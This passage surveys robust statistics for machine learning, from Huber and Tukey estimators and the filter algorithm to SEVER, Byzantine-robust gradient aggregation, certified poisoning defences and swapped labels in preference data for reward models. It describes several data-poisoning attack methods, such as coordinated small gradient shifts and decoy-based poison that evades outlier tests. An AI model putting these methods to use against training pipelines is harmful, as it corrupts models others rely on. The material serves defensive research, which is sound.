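Even with trustworthy inputs, the Huber estimator loses protection as the number of parameters grows. Donoho and Montanari (2015), in *Variance Breakdown of Huber (M)-estimators*, studied regression with normal inputs and errors only in the outputs, in the limit where the number of examples is a fixed multiple m of the number of parameters. Huber's original result for a single centre is a worst-case variance of 1/I, where I is the Fisher information of the hardest contaminated distribution. With m examples per parameter, the best-tuned Huber estimator has a worst-case variance of

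1/(I − 1/m),

and if I is no larger than 1/m, the worst-case variance is infinite.

At 5% contamination, the worst-case variance is 1.26 when examples are plentiful, 1.68 with five examples per parameter and 3.38 with two. At 10%, the values are 1.49, 2.12 and 5.84. With two examples per parameter, the worst-case variance becomes infinite at 19.2% contamination, whereas the same estimator applied to a single centre has a variance of only about 2 at that level. One explanation for the increase is that each residual includes the errors in all the fitted parameters, which makes good and bad examples harder to tell apart.

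Donoho and Montanari checked the result in a simulation with 500 examples and 250 parameters. At 5% contamination, moving the errors from a distance of 5 to 100 left the standard error of the estimate almost unchanged at about 1.85. At 18.75%, just below the critical level, the same change raised it from 3.5 to 37.9. In lectures in 1972, Huber passed on a rule from crystallographers to keep more than five observations per parameter. At five observations per parameter, the formula gives a critical contamination above 40%.

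## Robust averages in many dimensions

For single numbers, the median and Huber's estimator are robust, accurate and easy to compute. An item of data in machine learning is usually a list of many numbers, such as the 3,072 values of a small colour image, and can be treated as a point in a space with that many dimensions. Until 2016, every known method for averaging such points under contamination either had an error that grew with the number of dimensions or took a time that grew exponentially with it. The textbook chapter *Introduction to Robust Statistics* quotes Huber's remark that the slow methods could be said to "break down by failing to give a timely answer".

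### One per cent of bad points in 10,000 dimensions

Suppose each clean point has d = 10,000 independent normal coordinates with variance 1, and the goal is to estimate the centre μ of these points. The error is the straight-line distance between the estimate and μ. A clean point's squared distance from μ is the sum of 10,000 squared deviations that average 1 each, so its distance is about √d = 100. Nearly all clean points are between 98 and 102 from μ.

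An adversary who controls η = 1% of the data can place every bad point at distance 100 from μ in a single direction v. A test based on distance from μ cannot detect these points, because good points are typically just as far away. Together, the bad points move the mean by 0.01 × 100 = 1, or η√d in general. With a million points, the mean's sampling error is about √(d/n) = 0.1, so the attack moves the mean ten times as far as sampling error does.

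Taking the median of each coordinate separately does not help. If v runs along the diagonal, every coordinate of every bad point is too high by 1. Each median then moves by about 0.0127, the one-dimensional bias at 1% contamination, and the 10,000 errors combine to a distance of 100 × 0.0127 = 1.27, slightly more than the mean's error. The advantage of the coordinate-wise median is that its error stays at 1.27 if the adversary moves the bad points further out.

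The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the data, does no better. Every data point pulls on it with the same strength. The bad points all pull along v, while the good points pull almost at right angles to v, so they offer little resistance until the estimate has moved by about 1.

The bad points stand out when the data is projected onto v. In the resulting list of numbers, 99% follow a normal curve around zero and 1% sit at 100. The variance of this list is about 100, whereas clean data would have a variance of 1. *Robust mean estimation in high dimensions* (2025), a set of University of Washington lecture notes, therefore recommends statistics based on projections instead of lengths, but the statistician does not know v.

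### The Tukey median

In 1975, Tukey proposed a median for data in many dimensions. A point's *depth* is the smallest share of the data that any plane through the point can cut off on one side, and the Tukey median is the point with the greatest depth. In one dimension, it is the ordinary median.

It is accurate because a point far from μ cannot be as deep as μ. With unlimited data, every plane through μ has half of the clean points on each side, so μ still has a depth of at least 1/2 − η after the corruption. Consider a candidate at distance r from μ, and the plane through it perpendicular to the line joining it to μ. The side away from μ contains a share Φ(−r) of the clean points and at most a share η of bad ones. The candidate can match the depth of μ only if Φ(−r) is at least 1/2 − 2η, which at 1% contamination means that r is at most 0.05. This bound does not depend on the number of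 dimensions. Kamath (2025) reports in *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* that with n points in d dimensions, the error is at most a constant times (√(d/n) + η), and that no estimator can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

Finding the Tukey median of an arbitrary set of points is NP-hard, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would also solve a large class of problems with no known fast algorithm. An approximate version checks a finite set of directions, but the number needed grows exponentially with d. Even if it grew by only 10% per dimension, it would exceed 10⁴⁰⁰ for d = 10,000.

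However, NP-hardness concerns the worst possible arrangement of points, and a sample that is 99% normal is far from that. In *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical*, Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018) point out that on such data the Tukey median must be close to any other accurate estimate, because both are close to μ. An algorithm can therefore get near the Tukey median without computing it.

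### Why bounded variance keeps the mean in place

The fast methods depend on a lemma about variance. Let Z and Y be random numbers whose distributions are within total variation distance η of each other, and let each have variance at most σ². Then their means differ by at most

2σ√(η/(1 − η)),

which is roughly 2σ√η when η is small.

To prove this, pair the draws so that Z and Y differ with probability at most η. Let D = Z − Y and let Δ be the average of D. Since D is zero except with probability η, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives Δ² ≤ η × (average of D²). The average of D² is the variance of D plus Δ², and the variance of D is at most (σ + σ)² = 4σ². Therefore Δ² ≤ η(4σ² + Δ²), and solving for Δ gives the bound. (Bahng and Zhang, whose notes call this the fundamental lemma of robust mean estimation, leave out the Δ² on the right in their sketch, which affects only the constant.)

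The same bound holds in any number of dimensions. If both distributions have variance at most σ² in every direction, one can project them onto the line through their means and apply the lemma there.

This suggests an estimator that searches for a subset of (1 − η)n points whose variance is at most about 1 in every direction, and reports its average. Such a subset exists, since the surviving clean points form one. Any subset of this size shares at least (1 − 2η)n points with the original clean sample, so by the lemma, with 2η in place of η, the reported average is within 0.29 of the clean sample's average at 1% contamination. But trying every subset is impractical, because even with 1,000 points there are more than 10²³ ways to choose the ten to leave out.

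### The filter

Two groups found fast methods in 2016. The error of Lai, Rao and Vempala's method grows with the dimension d in proportion to √log d. The error of the method by Diakonikolas, Kamath, Kane, Li, Moitra and Stewart does not depend on the dimension, apart from the usual sampling error. The practical form of this second method is the filter, an algorithm that repeatedly finds the direction of excess variance and removes the points responsible.

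The filter is fast because searching over directions is much easier for variance than for depth. The covariance matrix lists the variance of each coordinate and the covariance of each pair. Its largest eigenvalue is the greatest variance in any direction, and the matching eigenvector gives that direction. Standard routines find both without trying directions one by one.

The greatest variance also shows whether the mean is trustworthy. Let λ be the greatest variance of the corrupted data in any direction and C that of the original clean sample. The University of Washington's *Spectral signatures and efficient certifiability* (2025) proves that the means of the two data sets are at most

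(√(2Cη) + √(ηλ))/(1 − η)

apart. In the example with 10,000 dimensions, λ is 100 and the bound is 1.15, close to the actual shift of 1. If λ were 1, the shift could be at most 0.24.

A version of the filter in the University of Washington's *Filtering from spectral signatures* (2025) works as follows.

1. Give each of the n points a weight of 1/n.
2. Compute the weighted mean and the direction v in which the weighted variance is greatest.
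3. If that variance is below a fixed threshold, stop and report the weighted mean.
4. Otherwise, score each point by the square of its distance from the weighted mean along v.
5. Multiply each weight by 1 − score/(highest score), then go back to step 2.

Each round takes more weight from the bad points than from the good ones. The weight that a group loses is proportional to its total weighted score, and the weighted scores of all the points add up to the variance along v. That variance is large, or the filter would have stopped. The good points contribute to it through their variance around their own mean, which is small by assumption, and through the squared distance between their mean and the current weighted mean. By the bound above, that squared distance is at most a small multiple of η times the variance along v, plus minor terms. These contributions make up less than half of the total,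 so the bad points lose more weight.

The bad points start with a total weight of η, so the good points can lose at most η before the bad points are gone. The notes prove that the filter stops within 2ηn + 1 rounds and has an error of order √η when the clean data has variance at most 2, the threshold is 11 and contamination is at most 10%. With a higher threshold, the same argument works for contamination up to about 13.4%.

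In the running example, the mean has moved by 1 along v. The good points contribute 0.99 × (1 + 1²) = 1.98 to the variance, and the bad points contribute 0.01 × 99² = 98. The bad points all have the highest score, 9,801, so the first round deletes them all, and the good points lose about 0.02% of the total weight.

The filter does not have to remove every bad point. Suppose the adversary divides the same 1% among 100 perpendicular directions. Each group moves the mean by 0.01, and the combined shift is 0.1 instead of 1. The variance in each of these directions is only about 2, so a filter with a threshold of 11 does not remove the points. Diakonikolas and Kane explain that bad points can move the mean far only if they push in a common direction, because those in random directions largely cancel out.

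For normally distributed data, the filter can use a threshold just above 1. It then looks for a cut-off along v beyond which there are many more points than a normal distribution would produce, and deletes everything past it. Among a million clean points, fewer than one on average would lie more than 5 standard deviations from the centre along a given direction, so a cluster of 10,000 points that far out must be almost entirely bad. Researchers have since applied the filter to the gradients used in training and to a neural network's internal representations of its inputs.

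### How small the error can be

For normal data, the minimum error is of order η. It rises to order √η if we assume only that the variance is at most 1 in every direction. For example, suppose one distribution is always 0, and another is 10 with probability 1% and 0 otherwise. The second has a mean of 0.1 and a variance of 0.99. An adversary who can corrupt 1% of the data (η = 1%) can make either distribution look like the other. It is then impossible to determine from the data whether rare large values are genuine or errors, so any estimator must be off by at least 0.05 in one of the two cases.

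Stronger assumptions about the tails allow a smaller error. The table gives the known rates under strong contamination with unlimited data. The numbers for η = 1% leave out constant factors. "Sub-Gaussian" means the tails are no heavier than a normal curve's. A bounded fourth moment means the average fourth power of the distance from the mean, measured along any direction, stays below a fixed limit.

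| Clean data | Smallest possible error | Error of fast algorithms | At η = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, known covariance | η | η√log(1/η) | 0.010 and 0.021 |
| Sub-Gaussian, known covariance | η√log(1/η) | η√log(1/η) | 0.021 for both |
| Bounded fourth moments, known covariance | η^(3/4) | η^(3/4) | 0.032 for both |
| Bounded fourth moments, unknown covariance | η^(3/4) | √η | 0.032 and 0.10 |
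| Variance at most 1 | √η | √η | 0.10 for both |

The surveys by Diakonikolas and Kane and by Kamath give an error of order η√log(1/η) for fast algorithms on normal data under strong contamination. Bahng and Zhang's notes give an error of order η, without the factor √log(1/η), which is about 1.5 at 10% contamination and 2.1 at 1%. Diakonikolas and Kane report a fast algorithm with error of order η only when the adversary can add points but not remove them.

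An adversary that can delete points can shift the mean along a direction v without raising the variance. Suppose it deletes the 1% of points furthest out along v and puts their replacements 2.7 units out on the opposite side. The deletions lower the variance along v, and the replacements restore it to 1. The mean moves by 0.054, about twice as far as the median along v, which moves by 0.025. The points along v have an odd distribution, but the filter misses it because it examines only directions with excess variance.

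Diakonikolas and Kane cite a proof that removing the extra factor takes more than polynomial time in the *statistical query* model, which covers algorithms that use the data only through approximate averages. This is strong evidence, but it does not rule out fast algorithms outside the model. Maleki, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Statistics*, describe the problem of finding a hidden pattern in a four-way table of size p in each direction. Statistical query algorithms need at least about p³ samples, but a method outside the model succeeds with about p².

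The gap in the fourth row of the table is larger. The University of Washington's *Some open problems in robust statistics (and friends)* (2025) lists as an open problem whether one can prove that fast algorithms cannot beat √η there. Some methods do better for certain distributions by checking higher moments with *sum-of-squares* programs, a family of large optimisation problems. Maleki and colleagues say these methods run in polynomial time but are impractical, and cite an estimate that a degree-6 program with 100 variables would need about a petabyte of memory.

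### Experiments on synthetic and genetic data

Diakonikolas and colleagues tested the filter on a laptop, using generated data in 100 to 400 dimensions with 1,000 points per dimension. Of these points, 90% came from a normal distribution with variance 1 in every direction and 10% from a noise distribution in which a few coordinates were large. They measured how much further each method's estimate was from the true centre than the mean of the clean points was.

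This excess error grew with the dimension for the ordinary mean, the geometric median, deleting distant points, and RANSAC, a method based on random subsets. Lai, Rao and Vempala's method did much better. The filter did best, with almost the same error as the clean mean. The pattern was the same for other noise distributions.

A second experiment estimated the covariance matrix. The filter checks for unusual fourth powers, because bad points that distort the variance show up in the fourth moments. This takes much more memory, so the tests stopped at 100 dimensions, with 200 points per dimension and 5% contamination. In the higher dimensions, the filter's excess error was around 0.0001, while Lai, Rao and Vempala's method had an excess error between 0.1 and 2.

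The genetic data came from a 2008 study of 1,387 Europeans. Plotting each person's data along the two directions of greatest variance produced a picture that resembled a map of Europe. Diakonikolas and colleagues took a 20-dimensional version of the data, rotated it at random and added artificial points. The map disappeared, and deleting distant points did not restore it, but filtering restored most of it. The filter also removed the data of some real people, particularly those from Eastern Europe and Turkey. Only four people in the data came from Turkey, so the filter treated them as outliers from a mainly Western European population. A robust method can therefore delete accurate data about a small minority.

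These results are encouraging, but the filter needed tuning. With cautious thresholds taken from the theory, a simple implementation often removed no outliers. The researchers adjusted the cut-off until the filter discarded a share of the data between 0.5 and 1.5 times the contamination fraction, which requires knowing that fraction. The noise also came from fixed distributions, not from an opponent who designed it with the filter in mind. The theorems cover such an opponent, but the constants in their guarantees may be large.

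### Computing time and sample size

Anderson and Phillips (2025) object in *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study* that all the near-optimal algorithms need many points relative to the dimension. One reason is that clean data vary by chance. For n points drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1 in every direction of d-dimensional space, the greatest sample variance in any direction is about (1 + √(d/n))². With 10,000 dimensions, this is about 1.2 for a million points but 4 for 10,000 points. A filter with a threshold just above 1 would then delete good points from a clean sample.

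The filter's running time depends mostly on the number of rounds. Finding the direction of greatest variance takes roughly nd steps per round, ignoring a logarithmic factor. An adversary who spreads the bad points over many perpendicular directions can force the filter to handle those directions one at a time. Deleting the most distant points beforehand limits the number of rounds to about d, for a total of about nd² steps. For a million points in 10,000 dimensions, that is 10¹⁴ steps, compared with 10¹⁰ to read the data once.

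*Tractable Gaussian Phase Retrieval with Heavy Tails and Adversarial Corruption* (2026) relies on a faster algorithm, whose running time is nearly proportional to nd, provided that the user knows an upper limit on the variance. But the error bounds for algorithms this fast can be too loose to be useful in practice. *Polynomial-Time Near-Optimal Estimation over Certain Type-2 Convex Bodies* (2025) restates the guarantee for another near-linear method, by Depersin and Lecué, with explicit constants. The guarantee requires that at most one point in 300 is bad. For a million points in 10,000 dimensions, of which 0.1% are bad, the error bound is about 112,000, although a single clean point lies only 100 from the centre. The actual error is probably far smaller, but the theorem does not prove that.

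Faster estimators can also be less accurate. *Improved Concentration for Mean Estimators via Shrinkage* (2025) considers how the error depends on the required probability of success. For n points in d dimensions, one algorithm with the ideal dependence takes about n^3.5 steps, or 10²¹ for a million points. The paper's own estimator takes only about nd steps, and its guarantee is the best known at that speed but falls short of the ideal. *The optimization landscape of robust high-dimensional mean estimation* (2026) notes a similar gap for a many-dimensional version of the trimmed mean, which discards extreme values before averaging. This version attains the best possible rate, but nobody has found a way to compute it in polynomial time.

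Kamath considers knowledge of η mostly unimportant for the estimate. It matters more for a confidence set, a region that should contain the true mean with a stated probability, because the region has to be large enough for the actual contamination. *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions* (2026) finds that the difficulty of computing such a region is closely tied to how much is lost by not knowing the contamination level.

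### Adversaries with less freedom

A minimum error remains even when the adversary cannot see the sample. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) proves that, after a small adjustment to η, hiding the sample barely changes how much data is needed to decide which of two distributions produced it. The error can shrink to zero only if there are limits on what the corrupted data can look like.

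*Learning Mixture Models via Efficient High-dimensional Sparse Fourier Transforms* (2026) gives one such case. The adversary may shift the centres of some points by any amount but must choose the shifts without seeing the random noise around each centre. If the statistician knows the distribution of the noise, a Fourier transform can separate the noise's effect from that of the centres. This leaves a sum of waves, one for each centre, and the strongest belongs to the true mean because most points share it. With enough data, the estimate can reach any desired accuracy.

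An adversary who can only make values go missing is also weaker. In *High-Dimensional Gaussian Mean Estimation under Realizable Contamination* (2026), each point disappears with a probability of at most η that may depend on its value. Given enough points, the paper's algorithm can estimate the mean of normally distributed data to any accuracy. For a target error δ well below η, the number of points in the paper's guarantee grows exponentially with (η/δ)², so halving the error quadruples the exponent. The algorithm's running time also grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

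Regression can work even when most outputs are wrong. *Information-Computation Tradeoffs for Noiseless Linear Regression with Oblivious Contamination* (2025) considers errors in the outputs that do not depend on the inputs. The correct examples all fit one line exactly, while the others have no common pattern, so the line can be found with enough data. These results suit faulty sensors or incomplete records better than deliberate poisoning, since an attacker has no reason to stay within such limits.

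### When most of the data are wrong

The limit of one half on the contamination holds in any number of dimensions. If the total variation distance between two distributions is at most 2η, an adversary who replaces a fraction η of the data can turn either distribution into an equal mixture of the two. Total variation distance never exceeds 1, so at η = 1/2 the adversary can do this for any pair of distributions, however far apart their means are.

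Beyond this limit, an algorithm can still use *list-decodable* estimation, which outputs a short list of candidates and guarantees that at least one is close to the true mean. If the share of good data, α, is only 10%, the adversary can build nine false clusters that look just like the real one, so the list needs at least ten entries. Lecture notes from the University of Washington describe a fast algorithm that comes close to this minimum. When the good data has bounded variance, its list has a length of order 1/α, and one entry is within order 1/√α of the true mean, whatever the dimension. A short list of randomly picked data points would probably include a good one too, but in d dimensions even a good point is about √d from the mean.

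A list is useful for clustering. If the data come from ten groups of equal size, any of them can be treated as the clean 10%, so the list contains an approximate centre for every group. Choosing a single answer from the list requires outside information, and Bahng and Zhang note that one trustworthy point can be enough. In 10,000 dimensions, such a point lies about 100 from the true mean, so it is a poor estimate by itself. However, its random error along the line between two candidates is only about 1. If the candidates are 10 apart and one of them is close to the true mean, the trustworthy point is almost always closer to that candidate.

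## Training a model on partly corrupted data

Most models learn by repeated averaging. For each training example, the gradient is the list of rates at which the loss rises as each parameter increases. One training step averages the gradients of the examples and moves the parameters a little way in the opposite direction:

new θ = old θ − step size × (average gradient).

The average gradient is a mean of points in a space with one dimension for each parameter, so a few corrupted examples can shift it just as they shifted the mean in 10,000 dimensions. A natural defence is to replace this mean with a robust estimate, such as the one the filter produces. If the good gradients have variance at most σ² in every direction, each step then follows the true gradient to within an error of order σ√η, regardless of the number of parameters.

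### Filtering by gradient

Filtering at every step is slow. In *Sever* (2018), Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues found that a round of filtering takes longer than a training step and that few of the rounds remove any points. Their method, SEVER, therefore trains first and filters afterwards:

1. Train the model in the usual way on the current examples.
2. Compute each example's gradient at the trained parameters and subtract the average gradient.
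3. Score each example as the filter does, by the square of its gradient's component along the direction of greatest variance.
4. If the scores add up to less than a set threshold, stop. Otherwise, draw a random cut-off between zero and the highest score, delete every example whose score reaches it, and return to step 1.

The earlier regression with one extreme input shows why the scores use gradients. A sixth example with input 100 and output 0 lowered the least-squares slope from 1 to 0.005. At that slope the bad example has a residual of only 0.55, the smallest of the six, so a rule that deletes the largest errors would delete a good example. The gradient, which is the residual multiplied by the input, is about 55 for the bad example and between −1 and −25 for the good ones. The resulting scores are about 2,990 for the bad example and at most 620 for the good ones. Step 4 always deletes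 the bad example. It also has a 21% chance of deleting the good example with input 5, but the slope returns to 1 either way.

SEVER's guarantee requires that, at every parameter setting the model may reach, the good examples' gradients have variance at most σ² in every direction and an average within σ√η of the true average gradient. If both conditions hold, then with probability at least 9/10, SEVER stops at parameters where the size of the true average gradient is at most of order σ√η, plus any error the training routine leaves.

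A small gradient means that no small change to the parameters would improve the model much. If the loss is convex (bowl-shaped), the model's average loss exceeds the minimum by at most order σ√η times the radius of the allowed parameter range. If the loss also curves upwards at a rate of at least ξ in every direction, the excess is at most of order ησ²/ξ. With σ = ξ = 1 and 1% contamination, that is about 0.01, ignoring constants.

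The proofs can require enormous samples. For linear regression with d input variables and a contaminated fraction η, the theorem requires about d⁵/η² examples, which is 3 × 10¹⁷ for 500 variables and 1% contamination. Diakonikolas and colleagues tested SEVER on a 500-variable problem with only 5,000 examples, and it still worked well.

Another test of SEVER used drug-discovery data, with 3,084 training examples and 410 input variables. In least squares, the fitted parameters depend on the sum, over all examples, of input times output. The attack added near-copies of a single point chosen to cancel that sum, which pushes the model towards predicting zero for everything. With 10% bad examples, SEVER's mean squared error was 1.42, compared with 1.51 to 2.33 for the other defences and 1.23 on clean data. Most of the other defences did worse than no defence, because they mainly deleted good examples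 and so increased the proportion of bad ones.

The second real data set contained 4,137 emails from Enron, each reduced to counts of 5,116 words. The task was to recognise spam with a linear classifier. The poison came from an algorithm in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) by Koh, Steinhardt and Liang. With 1% poison, SEVER's worst error over 96 versions of the attack was 7.3%, compared with 13.4% to 20.5% for the other defences. The error on clean data was 3%.

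With 3% poison, SEVER's worst error rose to 13.5%. The classifier's loss and gradient are both zero for any example that it classifies correctly by a wide enough margin, and this hid some of the poison. After SEVER deleted the visible outliers and retrained, the classifier misclassified the hidden ones, which then started to do harm. A third round of filtering reduced the error to at most 7.4% for the six attacks that had succeeded. However, the researchers added this round after seeing the failures, and a defender without clean test data would not know that two rounds were too few.

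### When some machines send false updates

Large training runs divide the data among many machines, called workers. Each worker computes a gradient on its share, and a central server averages the gradients. A *Byzantine* worker is one that may send the server anything, whether because of a fault or an attack.

*Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) points out that a single Byzantine worker can make the average of n updates equal any value U by sending nU minus the sum of the other updates. Two attackers together can also defeat a rule that picks the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. Suppose five honest workers send values near 0, one attacker sends 700 and the other sends 117, which is about the average of all seven values. The total squared distance is about 504,000 for each honest value and 408,000 for the second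 attacker's, so the server picks 117.

Their own rule, Krum, ignores distant updates. With n workers, of which at most f are Byzantine, it adds up each update's squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours and picks the update with the smallest sum. In the example, each sum covers the three nearest neighbours. The sums for the honest values are close to zero and the sum for the second attacker is about 41,000, so Krum picks an honest value.

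Krum's guarantee requires n, the number of workers, to exceed 2f + 2, where f is the number that are Byzantine. It also requires the true gradient to be much longer than the typical error in one worker's estimate of it. With 51 workers, 12 of them Byzantine, the gradient must be about 23 times as long as the error. If the two are initially the same length, each worker would have to average gradients over about 550 times as many examples per step to meet this condition. Krum also discards all but one of the updates. Blanchard and colleagues suggest repeating the selection to use more of them, and a rule of this type, MultiKrum, is the subject of *Byzantine Machine Learning* (2026).

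Two simpler rules treat each parameter separately: the coordinate-wise median, and the coordinate-wise trimmed mean, which drops the largest and smallest values before averaging. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) gives error rates for both. With m workers holding n examples each, and a share η of the workers Byzantine, the trimmed mean's error is of order

η/√n + 1/√(nm),

up to logarithmic factors. Here more data does reduce the harm from corruption. Each honest worker sends an average over n examples, so the honest values cluster more tightly as n grows, and a false value has to lie closer to them to escape trimming.

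The worst-case error of the median and trimmed mean also grows with the number of parameters, d. If the gradients are assumed only to have variance at most σ² in every direction, this error is of order σ√(ηd), while the best possible is σ√η, according to *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022). For a million parameters, the difference is a factor of 1,000. *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) recommends the two rules as simple, fast and accurate in low dimensions.

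### Small shifts that look like noise

All three rules depend on harmful updates being far from honest ones. But near the end of training, the true gradient is small and the honest updates scatter widely around it. *Fall of Empires* (2019) gives an example with three honest values, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, and two false ones, −4 and −2. The honest average is 0.1, but the median of all five is −0.1, so a server that uses the median moves the parameter the wrong way.

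Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019) turned this weakness into a general attack in *A Little Is Enough*. The attackers estimate the mean and standard deviation of each parameter's updates, using only their own data. They then all send the same update, shifted from the mean by a moderate number of standard deviations in every parameter. Suppose 24 of 50 workers are Byzantine. To form a majority of 26, they need two honest workers whose values lie beyond the false one, so they choose a value that about two workers in 50 would exceed by chance, 1.75 standard deviations above the mean. If two honest values do lie beyond it, the median equals the false value.

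Baruch and colleagues say this happens with high probability, but with 26 honest workers it happens for only about 28% of the parameters. The lower rate hardly weakens the attack, because for the other parameters the median still falls close to the highest honest values.

Krum fails for a different reason. Two honest updates differ by random noise in every parameter, with an average squared difference of 2σ², where σ is now the standard deviation for that parameter. A false update that is off by one standard deviation in every parameter also differs from an honest one by 2σ² on average, but its distance to the other attackers' copies is zero, so Krum treats it as the most central update.

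On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes, the model was 59.6% accurate without an attack. In the attack, about 20% of the 51 workers shifted every parameter by one standard deviation. Bulyan, listed in the table, uses Krum repeatedly to select a group of updates and then takes the group's trimmed mean.

| Rule | Relative fall in accuracy | Approximate accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
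| Plain average | 28% | 43% |
| Trimmed mean | 45% | 33% |
| Bulyan | 52% | 29% |
| Krum | 66% | 20% |

The plain average did best because averaging reduced the effect of the false updates to a shift of 0.2 standard deviations. Similarly, the ordinary mean was the best estimator for readings that had all moved slightly. However, a server cannot rely on the plain average, because one attacker could switch to sending a huge update at any time.

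Filtering by variance should detect this version of the attack, in which ten of the 51 updates are identical and each is off by one standard deviation in every parameter. If the noise is independent across parameters, these ten updates produce about eight times as much variance in the direction of their shift as the noise in the honest updates produces in any direction. The attackers could respond with a smaller shift. Even a small error per step may add up, since they can push the same way in every round.

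### Removing outliers before training

A defender who holds all the data can also delete suspicious examples before training. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, asked how much damage any poison that passes the outlier test can still do. Let F be the set of examples that the test accepts, and let κ be the number of poisoned examples divided by the number of clean ones. (A κ of 30% means that η, the poison's share of the combined data, is 23%.)

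Their argument starts from the average loss on the clean training data, which is close to the loss on new data if the model does not overfit. Losses are never negative, so adding the poison's loss can only increase the total. The trained model minimises that combined total, so it does at least as well on it as any other parameters θ would. For any fixed θ, the worst poison consists of copies of the single accepted example with the highest loss. The trained model's average loss is therefore at most

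U(θ) = (average clean loss at θ) + κ × (highest loss at θ of any example in F),

whichever θ one chooses. If some θ has a clean loss of 0.02 and no accepted example has a loss above 0.2, then poison with κ = 30% cannot push the trained model's loss above 0.08.

An algorithm looks for the θ with the lowest bound U by repeatedly finding the worst accepted example and adjusting θ to reduce U. The examples it finds form an actual attack, whose damage shows how tight the bound is. For convex losses, the gap between the damage and the bound shrinks to zero as the data set grows.

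Steinhardt and colleagues applied this to linear classifiers with two outlier tests. One rejects examples too far from the centre of their class, and the other rejects those too far from it along the line joining the two class centres. They first assumed that the defender knew the true centres. On MNIST-1-7, which contains handwritten ones and sevens, and Dogfish, which contains photographs of dogs and fish, no attack they tried raised the error above 4%, even with κ = 30%. The certified limits were 7% and 10%. But on IMDB, which contains film reviews, each represented by 89,527 word counts, poison with κ = 3% raised the error from 12% to 23%. Most of the words are irrelevant to a review's verdict, so an attacker can move examples in many directions without failing the tests.

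A real defender has to estimate the centres from the poisoned data. With κ up to 5%, the image data sets remained safe. With κ = 30%, the attack moved the estimated centres, which rotated the line between them and let in examples that the original tests would have rejected. The error rose from 1% to 40% on MNIST-1-7 and to 22% on Dogfish. An outlier test therefore also needs robust estimates.

These certificates bound only the average loss, so they do not protect any particular prediction. They also assume that the tests remove little of the clean data that matters, and computing them requires a clean copy of the data. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore present the method as a way to assess defences during design.

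In 2018, Koh and colleagues designed attacks to pass five outlier tests at once. Two were the tests described above. The other three rejected examples with a high loss, examples far from their nearest neighbours, and examples that did not fit the data's main directions of variation. The defender deleted the most suspicious 5% of each class.

The attack uses two main techniques. The first places the poison in tight clusters, so that each poisoned example has close neighbours. For the linear classifiers in the study, Koh and colleagues proved that two distinct poisoned points, one for each class, can achieve any effect that a more varied set can, provided the set of accepted examples is fixed and convex. The second technique uses a decoy, a set of parameters that performs badly on the test data but fits the training data fairly well. The attacker searches for accepted examples that make the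 decoy the best fit. These examples have a low loss once the model has learned the decoy, so a defence that removes high-loss examples misses them.

With κ = 3%, the strongest attack raised the error from 3% to 24% on the Enron emails and from 12% to 29% on IMDB, whichever test the defender used. An earlier version of the attack raised the error on Dogfish from 1% to 8% and barely affected MNIST-1-7, consistent with the 2017 certificates. Stronger regularisation, which limits how closely a model can fit its data, often made the damage worse, because the model could no longer fit both the poisoned and the clean examples.

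The attacker in these experiments knew the clean data, the test data and the training procedure. When the defender used a different loss function or stopped training early, the loss-based test removed much of the damage. Koh and colleagues did not test SEVER. It kept the error at about 7% against the same family of attacks on the Enron data when it ran for enough rounds.

Deleting outliers is harder still for someone who publishes a data set, because the filter has to protect several learning methods at once. Minchev, Dimitrov and Konstantinov study this problem in *LARP* (2025). They construct a case in which some filter allows the best method a squared error of order η², but every filter leaves the worst method with an error that does not shrink with η. For a group of Huber estimators, their bound grows with the square of the largest threshold k in the group, because an estimator with a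 large k behaves like the mean.

### Swapped preferences in human feedback

Developers of language models often train them on people's preferences. An annotator sees two answers and picks the better one. A *reward model* learns to give each answer a score r, and the developer then trains the language model to produce answers with high scores. The usual formula for the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is

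1/(1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

The difference r_A − r_B is the reward margin. If 90% of people prefer A, the margin is 2.20. If 20% of the labels are then swapped at random, only 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 10% = 74% of the labels favour A, and the margin falls by about half, to 1.05. A still scores higher, so checking only which answer scores higher would not reveal the corruption as long as fewer than half of the labels are swapped.

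In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) measured this effect on HH-RLHF, a public collection of human preferences. For DeBERTa, a model with 86 million parameters, the margin halved when 16.3% of the labels were swapped. For Gemma-2-2B, which has two billion parameters, it halved at 32.6%. Pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the preferred answer scores higher, fell by only 0.9 percentage points when 10% of the labels were swapped. For DeBERTa, it was still above 61% at 30%.

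A developer who picks the highest-scoring answer needs only the order of the scores, so a smaller margin does not necessarily lead to worse answers. Wu therefore tested the choices directly. For each of 200 prompts, a language model wrote 64 answers, and corrupted reward models picked the best from groups of different sizes. A reward model trained on clean labels judged the chosen answers. The benefit of choosing from a larger group shrank as the corruption increased, and at 50% it disappeared. The corrupted models' own scores kept rising with group size, so a developer who looked only at those scores would have seen steady improvement. Because the judge was also a model, users might have rated the answers differently.

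Random swaps are a mild form of corruption. When Wu swapped the labels of the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins, the signal almost disappeared. DeBERTa reversed its preference in 40% of pairs, close to the 44% that resulted from swapping half of all labels at random. It reversed its preference in only 23% when Wu swapped the 30% with the largest margins. Honest annotators are most likely to mislabel pairs with small margins, and an attacker could also target them.

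Annotators may not notice such errors. In a separate experiment, Wu asked 50 people to compare answers, then showed them the answer they had rejected as if they had chosen it and asked them to explain their choice. They failed to object in 91% of 200 trials. The experiment does not measure how often real labels are wrong. Wu also describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference data set. Correcting the bug changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples. People found it only by inspecting the data by hand, months after the data set was released.

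### Corrupted rewards

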